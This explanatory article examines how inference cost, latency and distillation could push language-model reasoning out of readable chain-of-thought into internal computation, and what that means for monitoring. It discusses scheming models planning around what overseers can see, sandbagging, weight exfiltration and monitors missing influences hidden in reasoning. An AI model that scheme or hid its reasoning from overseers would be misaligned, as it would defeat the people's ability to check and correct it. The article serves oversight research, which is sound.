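# Pressures to move AI reasoning from written text into model weights: distillation, latency and inference cost

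## Written reasoning and reasoning inside the network

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a hard question, the strongest models of 2026 usually write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before answering. This improves the answers and gives people something to check. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another model's actions and the reasoning text the second model wrote to plan them. But writing this text takes time and money, so developers have reasons to train models that reach the same answers with less of it or none. Reasoning that was once written out would then happen inside the network, where nobody can yet read it reliably.

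UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from tests on unreleased models that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The issue had already become a public dispute in September, when outside researchers said that OpenAI's model Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the two best-known people in the dispute, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had both signed a paper on the subject fourteen months earlier. That paper, *Chain of Thought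 Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), makes an argument about how these networks are built that is central to most of the later debate.

### How a network turns text into more text

Text enters the network as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer does arithmetic on what it receives from the layer below, using two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every question. The network computes the activations afresh for each text it processes. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, in which a layer can also draw on the activations of earlier tokens through an operation called attention. At the top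 of the stack, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and each pass yields one new token.

The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k), where S_k is the text so far, M is one forward pass and ⊕ means "append". The next pass can therefore get information from previous passes only through the tokens. In practice the software stores the activations of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but the network could rebuild them from the tokens alone. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board in each interval.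 Such a person would write down intermediate results and use the board as working memory, as the model uses its chain of thought.

A model that writes out its reasoning can use the results of earlier passes through the network as input to later ones. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, use 12 × 34 to illustrate the written working in their training data: 48 (12 × 4), then 360 (12 × 30), then the sum, 408. If each number is one token, the first pass produces 48. The second reads the question and the 48, and produces 360. The third has both numbers in its input and only has to add them.

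If the network has to answer at once, the whole calculation must fit into a single pass. Some layers have to produce an equivalent of 48 and 360, and later layers have to add them. The network can compute the two partial products in parallel because neither depends on the other, but the addition has to wait for both. A step that needs another step's result is called a serial step, and a network with a fixed number of layers can fit only a limited number of them in one pass.

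### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues trace where information can travel in a transformer. Each activation depends only on activations one layer below, at the same token or earlier ones. Information therefore moves only upward through the layers during a pass, and it returns to the bottom only when the token produced by one pass becomes input to the next. So any chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers must pass through a token at some point.

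In a model with 60 layers that answers at once, the longest chain of dependent steps is about 60 steps long. A longer question adds parallel computation but does not lengthen the chain. If the model writes 100 tokens before it answers, the chain can reach about 6,000 steps, but it must pass through a written token at least every 60 steps or so. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries only about 17 bits, while the activations at a single layer consist of thousands of numbers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) has since provided a way to calculate the limit on steps between written tokens for a given network. How much a model can achieve within that limit is a separate, empirical question.

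All this guarantees only that something the answer depends on passes through the tokens, not that a person can understand it. Levy and colleagues give a counterexample using the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number can be computed from the ones before. A procedure could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still work correctly, but anyone who read the text literally would be wrong about every entry.

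Korbak and colleagues reply that models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which leaves them with a strong tendency to use words the way people do. They combine this with the point about architecture into what they call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The need for working memory follows from the network's design, but the readability depends on how developers have trained models so far, and Korbak and colleagues expect that much heavier reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct final answers, however the model reached them) could erode it.

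### Having to write and tending to write

The paper distinguishes two reasons a chain of thought might be informative: necessity, where the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning, and propensity, where it could but writes its reasoning down anyway. The distinction also affects how to interpret the many experiments in which a chain of thought misrepresented what drove the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak argues that people overstate this problem because researchers so often test on tasks the model can do without the text, where the text may play no part in producing the answer.

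A large model today will write the partial products 48 and 360 if asked to show its working for 12 × 34, but it doesn't need them to get 408. Models can now do much harder multiplication this way. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-397B ten solved examples in the prompt and had it multiply pairs of four-digit numbers immediately, with no written steps. It got 90.6% right. As recently as October 2025, Bai and colleagues could cite GPT-4 and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model as failing at products of that size.

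Whether a task requires written reasoning therefore depends on the model, and the need weakens as models improve. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a chain of thought. Every task eventually stops being "sufficiently difficult" to require written reasoning for some generation of models. But people also keep giving models longer tasks, so oversight depends on whether tasks grow faster than models' ability to reason without writing.

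The two reasons also differ in how easily they can fail. A propensity can disappear as a side effect of training for something else. Korbak and colleagues mention that a length penalty, which lowers the training reward for long reasoning, might teach a model to skip important steps. Necessity is more robust because the steps have to happen somewhere, and training can only remove them from the text if the network can carry them out elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of monitors' success so far depends on each reason.

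### Scheming and written plans

People worry most here about scheming, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines as AI systems covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those their developers intended. "Strategically" refers to complex plans with many steps. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the reasoning involved more explicitly. He says a schemer behaves well because it calculates that doing so serves its power, and it has to be ready to stop behaving well when the time comes.

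On that view, a scheming model has a lot to work out, such as what its overseers can see and when an attempt would succeed. If this planning takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to do some of it in the chain of thought, where people may be able to read it.

Each of those conditions can fail. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think it likely for sabotage, or for a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, but less likely once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work, where some harmful actions may take little reasoning. The answer also depends on how scheming is defined. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counts any covert misalignment as scheming, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), which takes little planning when the question is easy.

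Monitoring can also fail when a model needs its chain of thought for the task, because what the monitor is looking for may never appear in it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records to sort into ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. Then they deleted one attribute from the record and measured how far the success rate fell. If the rate is p with the attribute and q without it, at least (p − q)/p of the correct answers depended on that attribute. A fall from 50% to 40%, for example, gives one fifth. This lower bound averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, yet the written reasoning almost never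 used either. Adding the attribute only once the model had settled on its answer produced roughly 7% and 14% of the full effect, which suggests that most of the influence worked through the written reasoning without showing in it.

This weakens the claim that necessary text is readable text, but probably less than it first seems to. The models were small, the attributes were harmless, and a slight bias spread over many passes differs from a plan. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become informative when the thing being monitored takes up many consecutive passes of its own. A long scheming plan would do so, but a persistent bias towards some goal, which slightly affects each step, seems closer to the case of the patient's sex.

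### Four things that can happen when the text shrinks

Suppose a model used to write 48, 360, 408 and now writes less, or only answers 408. At least four different changes could explain this, and they have different consequences for someone who wants to check the model. People tend to describe all of them as reasoning "moving into the weights".

The network may carry out the same steps internally. Bai and colleagues found this in a small two-layer network trained to multiply four-digit numbers with written steps, which they gradually removed. By the end it wrote no steps and got every product right. Attention in the lower layer picked out pairs of digits and stored their products, the upper layer retrieved them, and a simple linear readout could recover the running sums from the activations. For 12 × 34, this would mean that 48 and 360 still exist as activations. A researcher who has access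 to the network and knows what to look for could find these steps, but an ordinary monitor loses that evidence and sees only the model's actions. Taylor and co-authors at UK AISI consider monitoring actions a minimum for oversight, but not sufficient on its own.

The network may also have no steps to show, because it recalls the answer or guesses it. It may have seen 12 × 34 in training, or it may combine "a bit over 400" with "ends in 8". When Bai and colleagues trained a network of the same kind on questions and answers alone, it learned the outer digits of the product but never the middle ones, which depend on many partial products at once. It got fewer than 1% of the products completely right. When a network recalls or guesses, the reader sees less text, but there is no long unwritten calculation, and so no long unwritten plan. The network can still reproduce a bad habit, because that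 requires no planning. A correct guess and an internal calculation look the same on a single question, but unfamiliar questions help to distinguish them. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers to multiply, so recall is an unlikely explanation for Qwen's 90.6%.

A model may also write the same steps in fewer words. For example, "First I multiply 12 by 4, which gives 48" becomes "48". As long as every step stays, the reader loses only padding. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, still count such text as a readable bottleneck even after aggressive length penalties. However, their criterion concerns how developers made the model, and it holds even where the text has become illegible in practice. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Bakker and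 Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list compression among the things that had made their test models harder to monitor, although further training improved monitorability. One reason may be that a model that writes tersely can begin to leave out steps and do them inside the network, as when it writes only "360, 408" and calculates the 48 internally.

The last possibility is that the model passes its reasoning steps along as vectors. In designs such as Coconut, the network's final activations are fed back as the next input without producing a token. This also removes evidence of the reasoning, unless someone finds a way to translate the vectors into words. An ordinary transformer calculating internally is still limited by its fixed number of layers, and Korbak and colleagues built their argument on that limit. Feeding vectors back removes it. If the 60-layer model feeds back 100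 vectors where it used to write 100 tokens, its longest chain is again about 6,000 links, and it need not contain any readable words.

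## What written reasoning costs in money and time

A model that answers 408 directly, without first writing 48 and 360, saves two forward passes, which is too little to justify retraining it. But a reasoning model may write 8,000 tokens before a short answer. Those tokens take 8,000 forward passes that must run one after another, and they add to both the computing bill and the user's wait.

### Why output tokens are slow and expensive

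Providers run large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Before a GPU can calculate with a model's weights it has to fetch them from its memory, and it has to fetch them again for every new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out what follows from this. In the simplest case, with one chip and a short text:

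time per token = the larger of (size of the weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and batch size is the number of requests that share a pass. Most of Erdil's figures are for Nvidia's H100, which has 80 GB of memory and reads at most 3.3 TB a second. Reading all 80 GB takes about 24 milliseconds. The chip would have to read a model that filled its memory in full for each token, so it could not give any one user more than about 41 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic.

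One read of the weights can serve many users, so providers group requests into batches. On an H100, with two bytes per weight, reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic when a batch has about 300 requests. In smaller batches, the chip's arithmetic units are idle for part of the time while it reads memory, so each token costs more. Increasing the batch beyond 300 makes everyone wait longer without further reducing the cost per token. Providers can also spread a model over several chips, so that each chip reads only a part of it. But the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and Erdil concludes that on short texts these exchanges limit speed more than memory does. The best speed Erdil calculates for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, is 122 tokens a second, using 48 chips and ignoring cost.

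Input is much easier to process than output because the whole question is available at the start. The network can process all its tokens in parallel, and one read of the weights serves thousands of them. Erdil estimates that at practical speeds a chip does three to five times as much useful arithmetic per second when it takes in a question as when it generates text. In late 2026, the ratio of output to input prices is at the upper end of that range. For example, Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its strongest generally available model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

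Long texts add further time and expense. For every new token, the network has to read the KV cache, which holds the stored activations of all the earlier tokens. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) gives its size as 2 × batch size × context length × bytes per number × layers × width of the vectors. Every user has a different text, so users who share a pass can't share these reads. Erdil works through the case of Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 KB per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for each new token, compared with 244 GB of weights. Once more than about seven such users share a pass, their caches take longer to read than the weights. At $2 an hour per chip, reading the caches alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. The caches also take up memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB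 in total, which leaves room beside the weights for about 11 users with 100,000-token contexts.

Written reasoning also goes into the key-value cache. In Mistral Large 2, 8,000 reasoning tokens add 2.9 GB that the chips must reread for every later token. Newer designs reduce this load. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 KB per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2.

### The bill and the wait for one question

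With prices quoted per million tokens, the cost of a request is:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Providers charge for reasoning tokens as output, whether or not they show them to the user. The delay is:

delay = time to first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second

The first token a reasoning model produces is usually part of its reasoning. *Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, therefore also defines a time to first *answer* token, which includes the thinking time and is the wait a user notices.

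In an illustrative case, a model reads a 1,000-token question, then writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer at 100 tokens a second. The prices used here are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which OpenAI set for GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
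|---|---|---|
| Input cost | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| Output cost | $0.083 | $0.003 |
| Total cost | $0.085 | $0.005 |
| Time to generate the output | 83 seconds | 3 seconds |

Reasoning makes this request 17 times as expensive and about 28 times as slow, leaving aside the short time to first token.

### When reasoning pays for itself

Suppose the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 90%. Over a hundred questions it costs $8 more and yields 30 more right answers, so each extra right answer costs about $0.27. If wrong answers are merely useless, the reasoning is worth its cost when a right answer is worth more than $0.27. If wrong answers do harm, a right answer can be worth less than that, as long as its value plus the harm avoided exceeds $0.27. A correct fix to a company's software is easily worth the cost, but a correct label on one of ten million customer emails may not be.

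This calculation leaves out the time spent waiting. If someone whose time is worth $30 an hour waits the extra 80 seconds, that costs $0.67, more than eight times the price of the tokens, and a right answer now has to be worth about $2.50. This is an upper estimate because people can do something else while they wait, but some buyers do pay to wait less. OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a Fast mode that its launch page lists at up to twice the speed for twice the price. At Astra's launch prices of $10 and $50, and the 54 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured, the request in the example would cost $0.425 and take about two and a half minutes. Fast mode would save up to 77 seconds for another $0.425, so anyone who chooses it for such a request pays at least $20 for each hour of waiting saved.

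Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a training run after which the model gives the same answers without written reasoning. Each query then saves $0.08, so the run pays for itself after 12.5 million queries. A service that gets a million queries a day would reach that in under two weeks. The developer's cost per token is presumably below the list price, and if it is half, the run pays for itself after 25 million queries.

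The calculation is much more sensitive to accuracy. If the retrained model gets 85% right instead of 90%, and a right answer is worth $1, the lost answers use up $0.05 of the $0.08 saved per query, and the run needs 33 million queries to break even. If a right answer is worth more than $1.60, retraining never pays for itself. So the financial case for removing reasoning is strongest for easy, repetitive questions in enormous numbers, and weakest for hard tasks where a mistake is expensive. This is mildly reassuring for oversight, since a model planning serious sabotage would more likely be working on hard tasks like these, but developers often sell one model for both kinds of work.

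### What models spent on their tasks in 2026

Reasoning models made testing expensive as soon as they appeared. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gave Artificial Analysis' bill in 2025 as about $5,200 for 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 for more than 80 others, or roughly $430 a model against $30 or less. In June 2026 the firm began to publish the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests with a growing share of long tasks for AI agents. In the first results, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a range from $0.04 to $3.25 and from 1.5 to 13.5 minutes a task. The slowest model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.8, a higher-scoring model from the same company, because it wrote more tokens. (The firm has changed its index several times since, so dollar figures from different versions do not compare.)

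By September, models with the same score could write very different amounts. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra at its highest setting used 27,000 output tokens a task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable $7.63, although the two models had the same prices for ordinary input and output.

These figures also show that the worked example exaggerates what agents could save. At $50 per million, 27,000 output tokens cost $1.35, roughly two fifths of Astra's $3.26. Much of the rest is for input, because an agent works in many turns and the model processes the accumulated text again at each turn. A conference talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gives a range of 20 to 100 turns per task. Output includes code and answers as well as reasoning, so removing the reasoning would directly save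 less than two fifths of the total, plus any cost of rereading it in later turns. The saving would still be worthwhile, but far smaller than a factor of 17.

Most developers now let customers choose how much a model reasons. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the highest used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest and scored 66 instead of 58. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and added $1.04 to the $2.72 cost of each task. If each point meant one more task solved in every hundred, which is only roughly true, each additional success would cost $104. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that, on a test of long office projects, Opus 5 cost $10.41 a task at its "high" setting and $17.79 at "max". Some models can also skip reasoning altogether. By early November,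 Artificial Analysis listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash twice, once with high effort and once without reasoning.

Fable thus keeps most of its score without the great majority of its output tokens. A developer looking for savings would naturally start by cutting the text that adds little to the score, which supports shortening the reasoning much more than removing it.

OpenAI also simulated latency on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The speedup could come from shorter reasoning, fewer actions or faster generation, so the result mainly shows that OpenAI regards speed as a selling point. But on the same page, OpenAI gives Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps as one reason its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

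A company that charges by the token can still profit from shortening its model's reasoning, as Astra shows. OpenAI set Astra's price per token at 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra used a third as many tokens in coding tasks. Customers paid about 15% more per task for a model that scored seven points higher. Because customers compare what a finished task costs, a developer whose model writes less can raise the price of each token and keep part of the saving. With subscriptions the incentive is simpler, since the company avoids the cost of producing every token the model does not write.

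Writing less may have lowered the quality of Astra's work. On a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra averaged 24 turns to Sol's 45, and its rating was about 45 points lower. Artificial Analysis reports both differences but doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Uses that cannot wait

In some products, a long wait is unacceptable at any price. If a voice assistant has to start speaking within a second, a model that generates 100 tokens a second can write fewer than 100 tokens of reasoning first. At the same speed, a model controlling a robot that has to correct its movements ten times a second can write fewer than ten tokens before each correction. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a wait of 214 seconds before the first answer token at the highest effort, which at 54 tokens a second is about 11,500 tokens of thinking.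 At low effort the wait was 2.46 seconds, and Artificial Analysis measured 2.27 seconds for Fable 5.1. Either wait would be an awkward pause in a conversation, yet at Astra's speed it allows little more than a hundred tokens.

Designers can work around this and keep the written reasoning. One fast model can keep a conversation going while a slower one reasons in the background, and a robot can follow a plan that a model wrote before the robot had to move. Artificial Analysis' test with a simulated humanoid robot allows some of this advance planning. Each model practices a task five times, then starts the scored attempts with only the notes and code it wrote during practice. The pressure to answer without written reasoning is strongest in these uses, but it applies to decisions that must be made immediately, and much of the planning can happen earlier.

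People also seem to pay for speed when they don't have to. Erdil assumed that a token's value to a customer grows as some power of the speed at which it arrives, and found that a power of about 3 best explained the speeds and prices providers offered in 2024. A token would then be worth eight times as much if it arrived twice as fast. This is a rough fit to a simple model, and most language models in 2024 did not yet reason at length. Speed should matter more now, when a customer waits for 8,000 tokens before the answer.

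### Long reasoning during training

Developers also pay for the reasoning a model writes during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times before each weight update. Suppose each update uses 500 problems, with 16 attempts per problem and 8,000 tokens per attempt. That is 64 million tokens, which cost $640 at the example's output price, so a thousand updates cost $640,000.

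Adding chips lets developers run more attempts in parallel but does little to speed up any single attempt. If the longest attempt in each training round runs to 60,000 tokens, then at 100 tokens a second the round takes ten minutes, and a thousand rounds take about a week even if everything else is instantaneous. Developers can avoid some of this delay by starting the next round before the slowest attempts finish, but the model then learns from the output of a slightly outdated version of itself. Halving the length of the reasoning would still let them fit up to twice as many rounds into the same week. This gives them a reason to shorten it, for instance with a length penalty, even if customers are willing to pay for every token.

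### Whether cheaper tokens relieve the pressure

Steeply falling prices weaken the financial case for removing written reasoning. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize work at the research group Epoch AI and find that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004. If the saving per query in the worked example fell at that rate, it would drop from $0.08 to about $0.006 within a year, and recovering the $1 million cost of the training run would take over 160 million queries instead of 12.5 million. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a slow project to remove the written reasoning from one model could easily lose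 money.

The rate at which AI performance gets cheaper varies a good deal. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and its summary gives price declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on a hard mathematics competition to 24.5-fold on an easier set of problems.

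The 13-fold decline in the cost of reaching a given score also cannot count in full as relief from the pressure to reduce written reasoning. That cost depends on both the price of a token and the number of tokens the model needs, so part of the decline may come from reasoning that was shortened because of that pressure.

Speculative decoding produces text faster without changing what the model writes. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process input. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gave it q, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone, so someone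 reading the chain of thought loses nothing by the speedup. Erdil found that the large model typically accepts 70% to 90% of drafted tokens, and that at 80% the method roughly doubled the speed of Llama 3.1 405B for about the same cost per token.

Whether cheaper tokens weaken the pressure to remove written reasoning depends on how much more reasoning people use as a result. The most a developer can save by removing it is the number of queries × reasoning tokens per query × cost per token. If the cost per token falls 13-fold while the total number of reasoning tokens grows 13-fold, the incentive is unchanged.

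There is some evidence of such growth. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it cut the price of rereading stored input by 75%, which saved about $1.40 a task. But the model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and the cost of a task rose by 20%. GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week after the model it replaced, used 10% to 30% more output tokens than that model, though a task still cost 31% less at the highest setting. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising sharply. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, describes businesses complaining about sharply rising AI bills in the same month that Epoch AI published its data on falling prices. Such bills add to the appeal of looped transformers and other designs that are meant to give the same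 results with less computing.

In November, by contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches September's Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The most likely explanation for this mixed record is that developers lengthen reasoning where it still raises scores and shorten it elsewhere. If so, cheaper tokens weaken the case for removing reasoning from any particular task, but they also lead people to use models for new tasks that need a lot of it, and the total bill stays large enough to be worth cutting.

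Better chips and smaller models reduce cost more than they reduce delay. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips has raised speed by only about 25% at a given cost per token. Shrinking a model reduces the arithmetic per token in direct proportion, but by Erdil's rule of thumb, speed rises only with the square root of the reduction in size. Suppose that next year a model with a thirteenth of the weights gives the same answer with the same 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The request that cost $0.085 would then cost less than a cent, but the wait would fall only from 83 seconds to about 23.

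## Distillation: when the student copies the reasoning and when it drops it

Developers often make a smaller, cheaper model by distillation, which means training it (the student) on text that a larger model (the teacher) wrote. Distillation can spread written reasoning to more models or remove it, depending on how much of the teacher's text the student has to reproduce.

### What the student has to predict

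Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, give the usual training loss. For a single example it is:

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's text, y_<t is the teacher's text before it, and p is the probability the student gives y_t. The loss is low when the student gives each of the teacher's tokens a high probability, and training adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss.

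Suppose the question is how many pencils there are in 12 boxes of 34, and the teacher writes 48, 360, 408, each number being one token. In trace distillation the student trains on all of it:

loss = −log p(48 | question) − log p(360 | question, 48) − log p(408 | question, 48, 360)

In answer distillation the developer deletes the reasoning first, which leaves one term:

loss = −log p(408 | question)

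Suppose that before training, the student gives each of the three small steps a probability of 80%, but gives 408 only 2% when answering straight from the question. Using natural logarithms, the total loss is 0.67 for trace distillation and 3.91 for answer distillation. Trace distillation only has to make three easy steps more reliable, and the student will still need to write them out. Answer distillation has to improve one difficult prediction, and the training data contain no hint of how to reach it. The student can lower that loss by learning to multiply internally or by memorizing that this question goes with 408.

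It is hard to train a model to multiply internally using only problems and answers, as Bai and colleagues showed with a small network. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on about 808,000 five-digit multiplications with no working shown. It got 2% of new problems right.

### The small R1 models write as much as their teacher

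The best-known commercial case of distillation is a family of small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first rewarded a model for correct final answers in a fixed format, and that the model's reasoning grew longer throughout this training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek had R1, which has 671 billion weights, write out solutions to a large set of problems, kept the correct ones, and trained existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on the full text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the number of examples at about 800,000.

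This is trace distillation, and it greatly improved the student's scores. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while its R1-distilled version scored 89.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the score rose from 29.0% to 46.3%.

The students' reasoning was also about as long as R1's. Li and colleagues trained a student of their own on R1's full text, and it wrote an average of 8,741 tokens per GPQA Diamond question. R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of contest mathematics problems. When told to answer directly without thinking, the student still wrote 5,134 tokens. Distillation saves computation here because the student is a smaller network. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so a student with 7 billion needs about a fifth of the arithmetic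 per token, for roughly as many tokens.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on smaller models and found that distillation gave better results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that small models rarely discover good reasoning strategies by trial and error but can imitate those a larger model has found. So in 2025, the cheapest known way to get a capable small model also made it reason in readable text.

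Very small students may learn more of a teacher's style than its substance. Kim and colleagues distilled models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights from teachers that reasoned at various lengths. In 41 of the 54 combinations of teacher and student, the student scored lower than it had before distillation. The training could change each of a student's weight matrices in only 16 directions, and between five and eight of these were common to the students whose teachers reasoned at length. When Kim and colleagues deleted the shared directions, words such as "wait" and "recheck" fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their former rate, and the students mostly wrote short, complete solutions. In many of the combinations, deleting other large parts of the update had almost as much effect, so it is uncertain exactly where the habit of writing at length is stored. No deletion raised average accuracy above its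 level before distillation. The long monologue in these students was largely a writing habit, and the deletions gave no evidence that the same reasoning continued inside the network without it.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

The clearest early test of answer distillation is from 2024. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used a single model, Llama-2-70B-chat, as both teacher and student. Their title borrows the psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). For a language model, they count any method that produces intermediate text as System 2. The procedure has three steps:

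1. Run a slow method on many questions whose correct answers nobody has supplied. Keep the final outputs and throw away the intermediate text.
2. Filter for self-consistency. Run the method several times on each question and keep the majority answer, or drop the question if there is no majority. Where the task is to choose the better of two replies, swap their order and keep the example only if the same reply wins both times.
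3. Train the original model to give the remaining outputs straight from the questions.

Yu and colleagues tried this with ordinary chain of thought and three other slow methods. Rephrase and Respond has the model restate a question in more detail and answer the restated version. System 2 Attention has it rewrite the prompt without irrelevant or biased material before answering. Branch-Solve-Merge, which they used for judging replies, has the model list criteria, score each reply on each one separately and average the scores.

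| Task | Slow method | Direct answers before | With the slow method | Direct answers after | Tokens, slow method → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase and Respond | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | Rephrase and Respond | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the prompt | System 2 Attention | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
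| Judging replies (agreement with people) | Branch-Solve-Merge | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

The judging result is the most impressive commercially. The distilled model needed four tokens where the slow method needed over two thousand, and it agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did (44.7%) when both answered directly. On MT-bench, a second test with different conversations, agreement rose from 28.1% to 72.4%.

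The jump to 98% on joining letters needs a different explanation, because the student did far better than the method it learned from. The task is trivial once a model has learned what to do, and 200 training examples were apparently enough for that. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own filtered *direct* answers, without the slow method, accuracy still rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. Distilling the slow method without the filter gave 87.5% instead of 98%. Much of the gain therefore came from training on clean examples, and little from moving reasoning into the weights.

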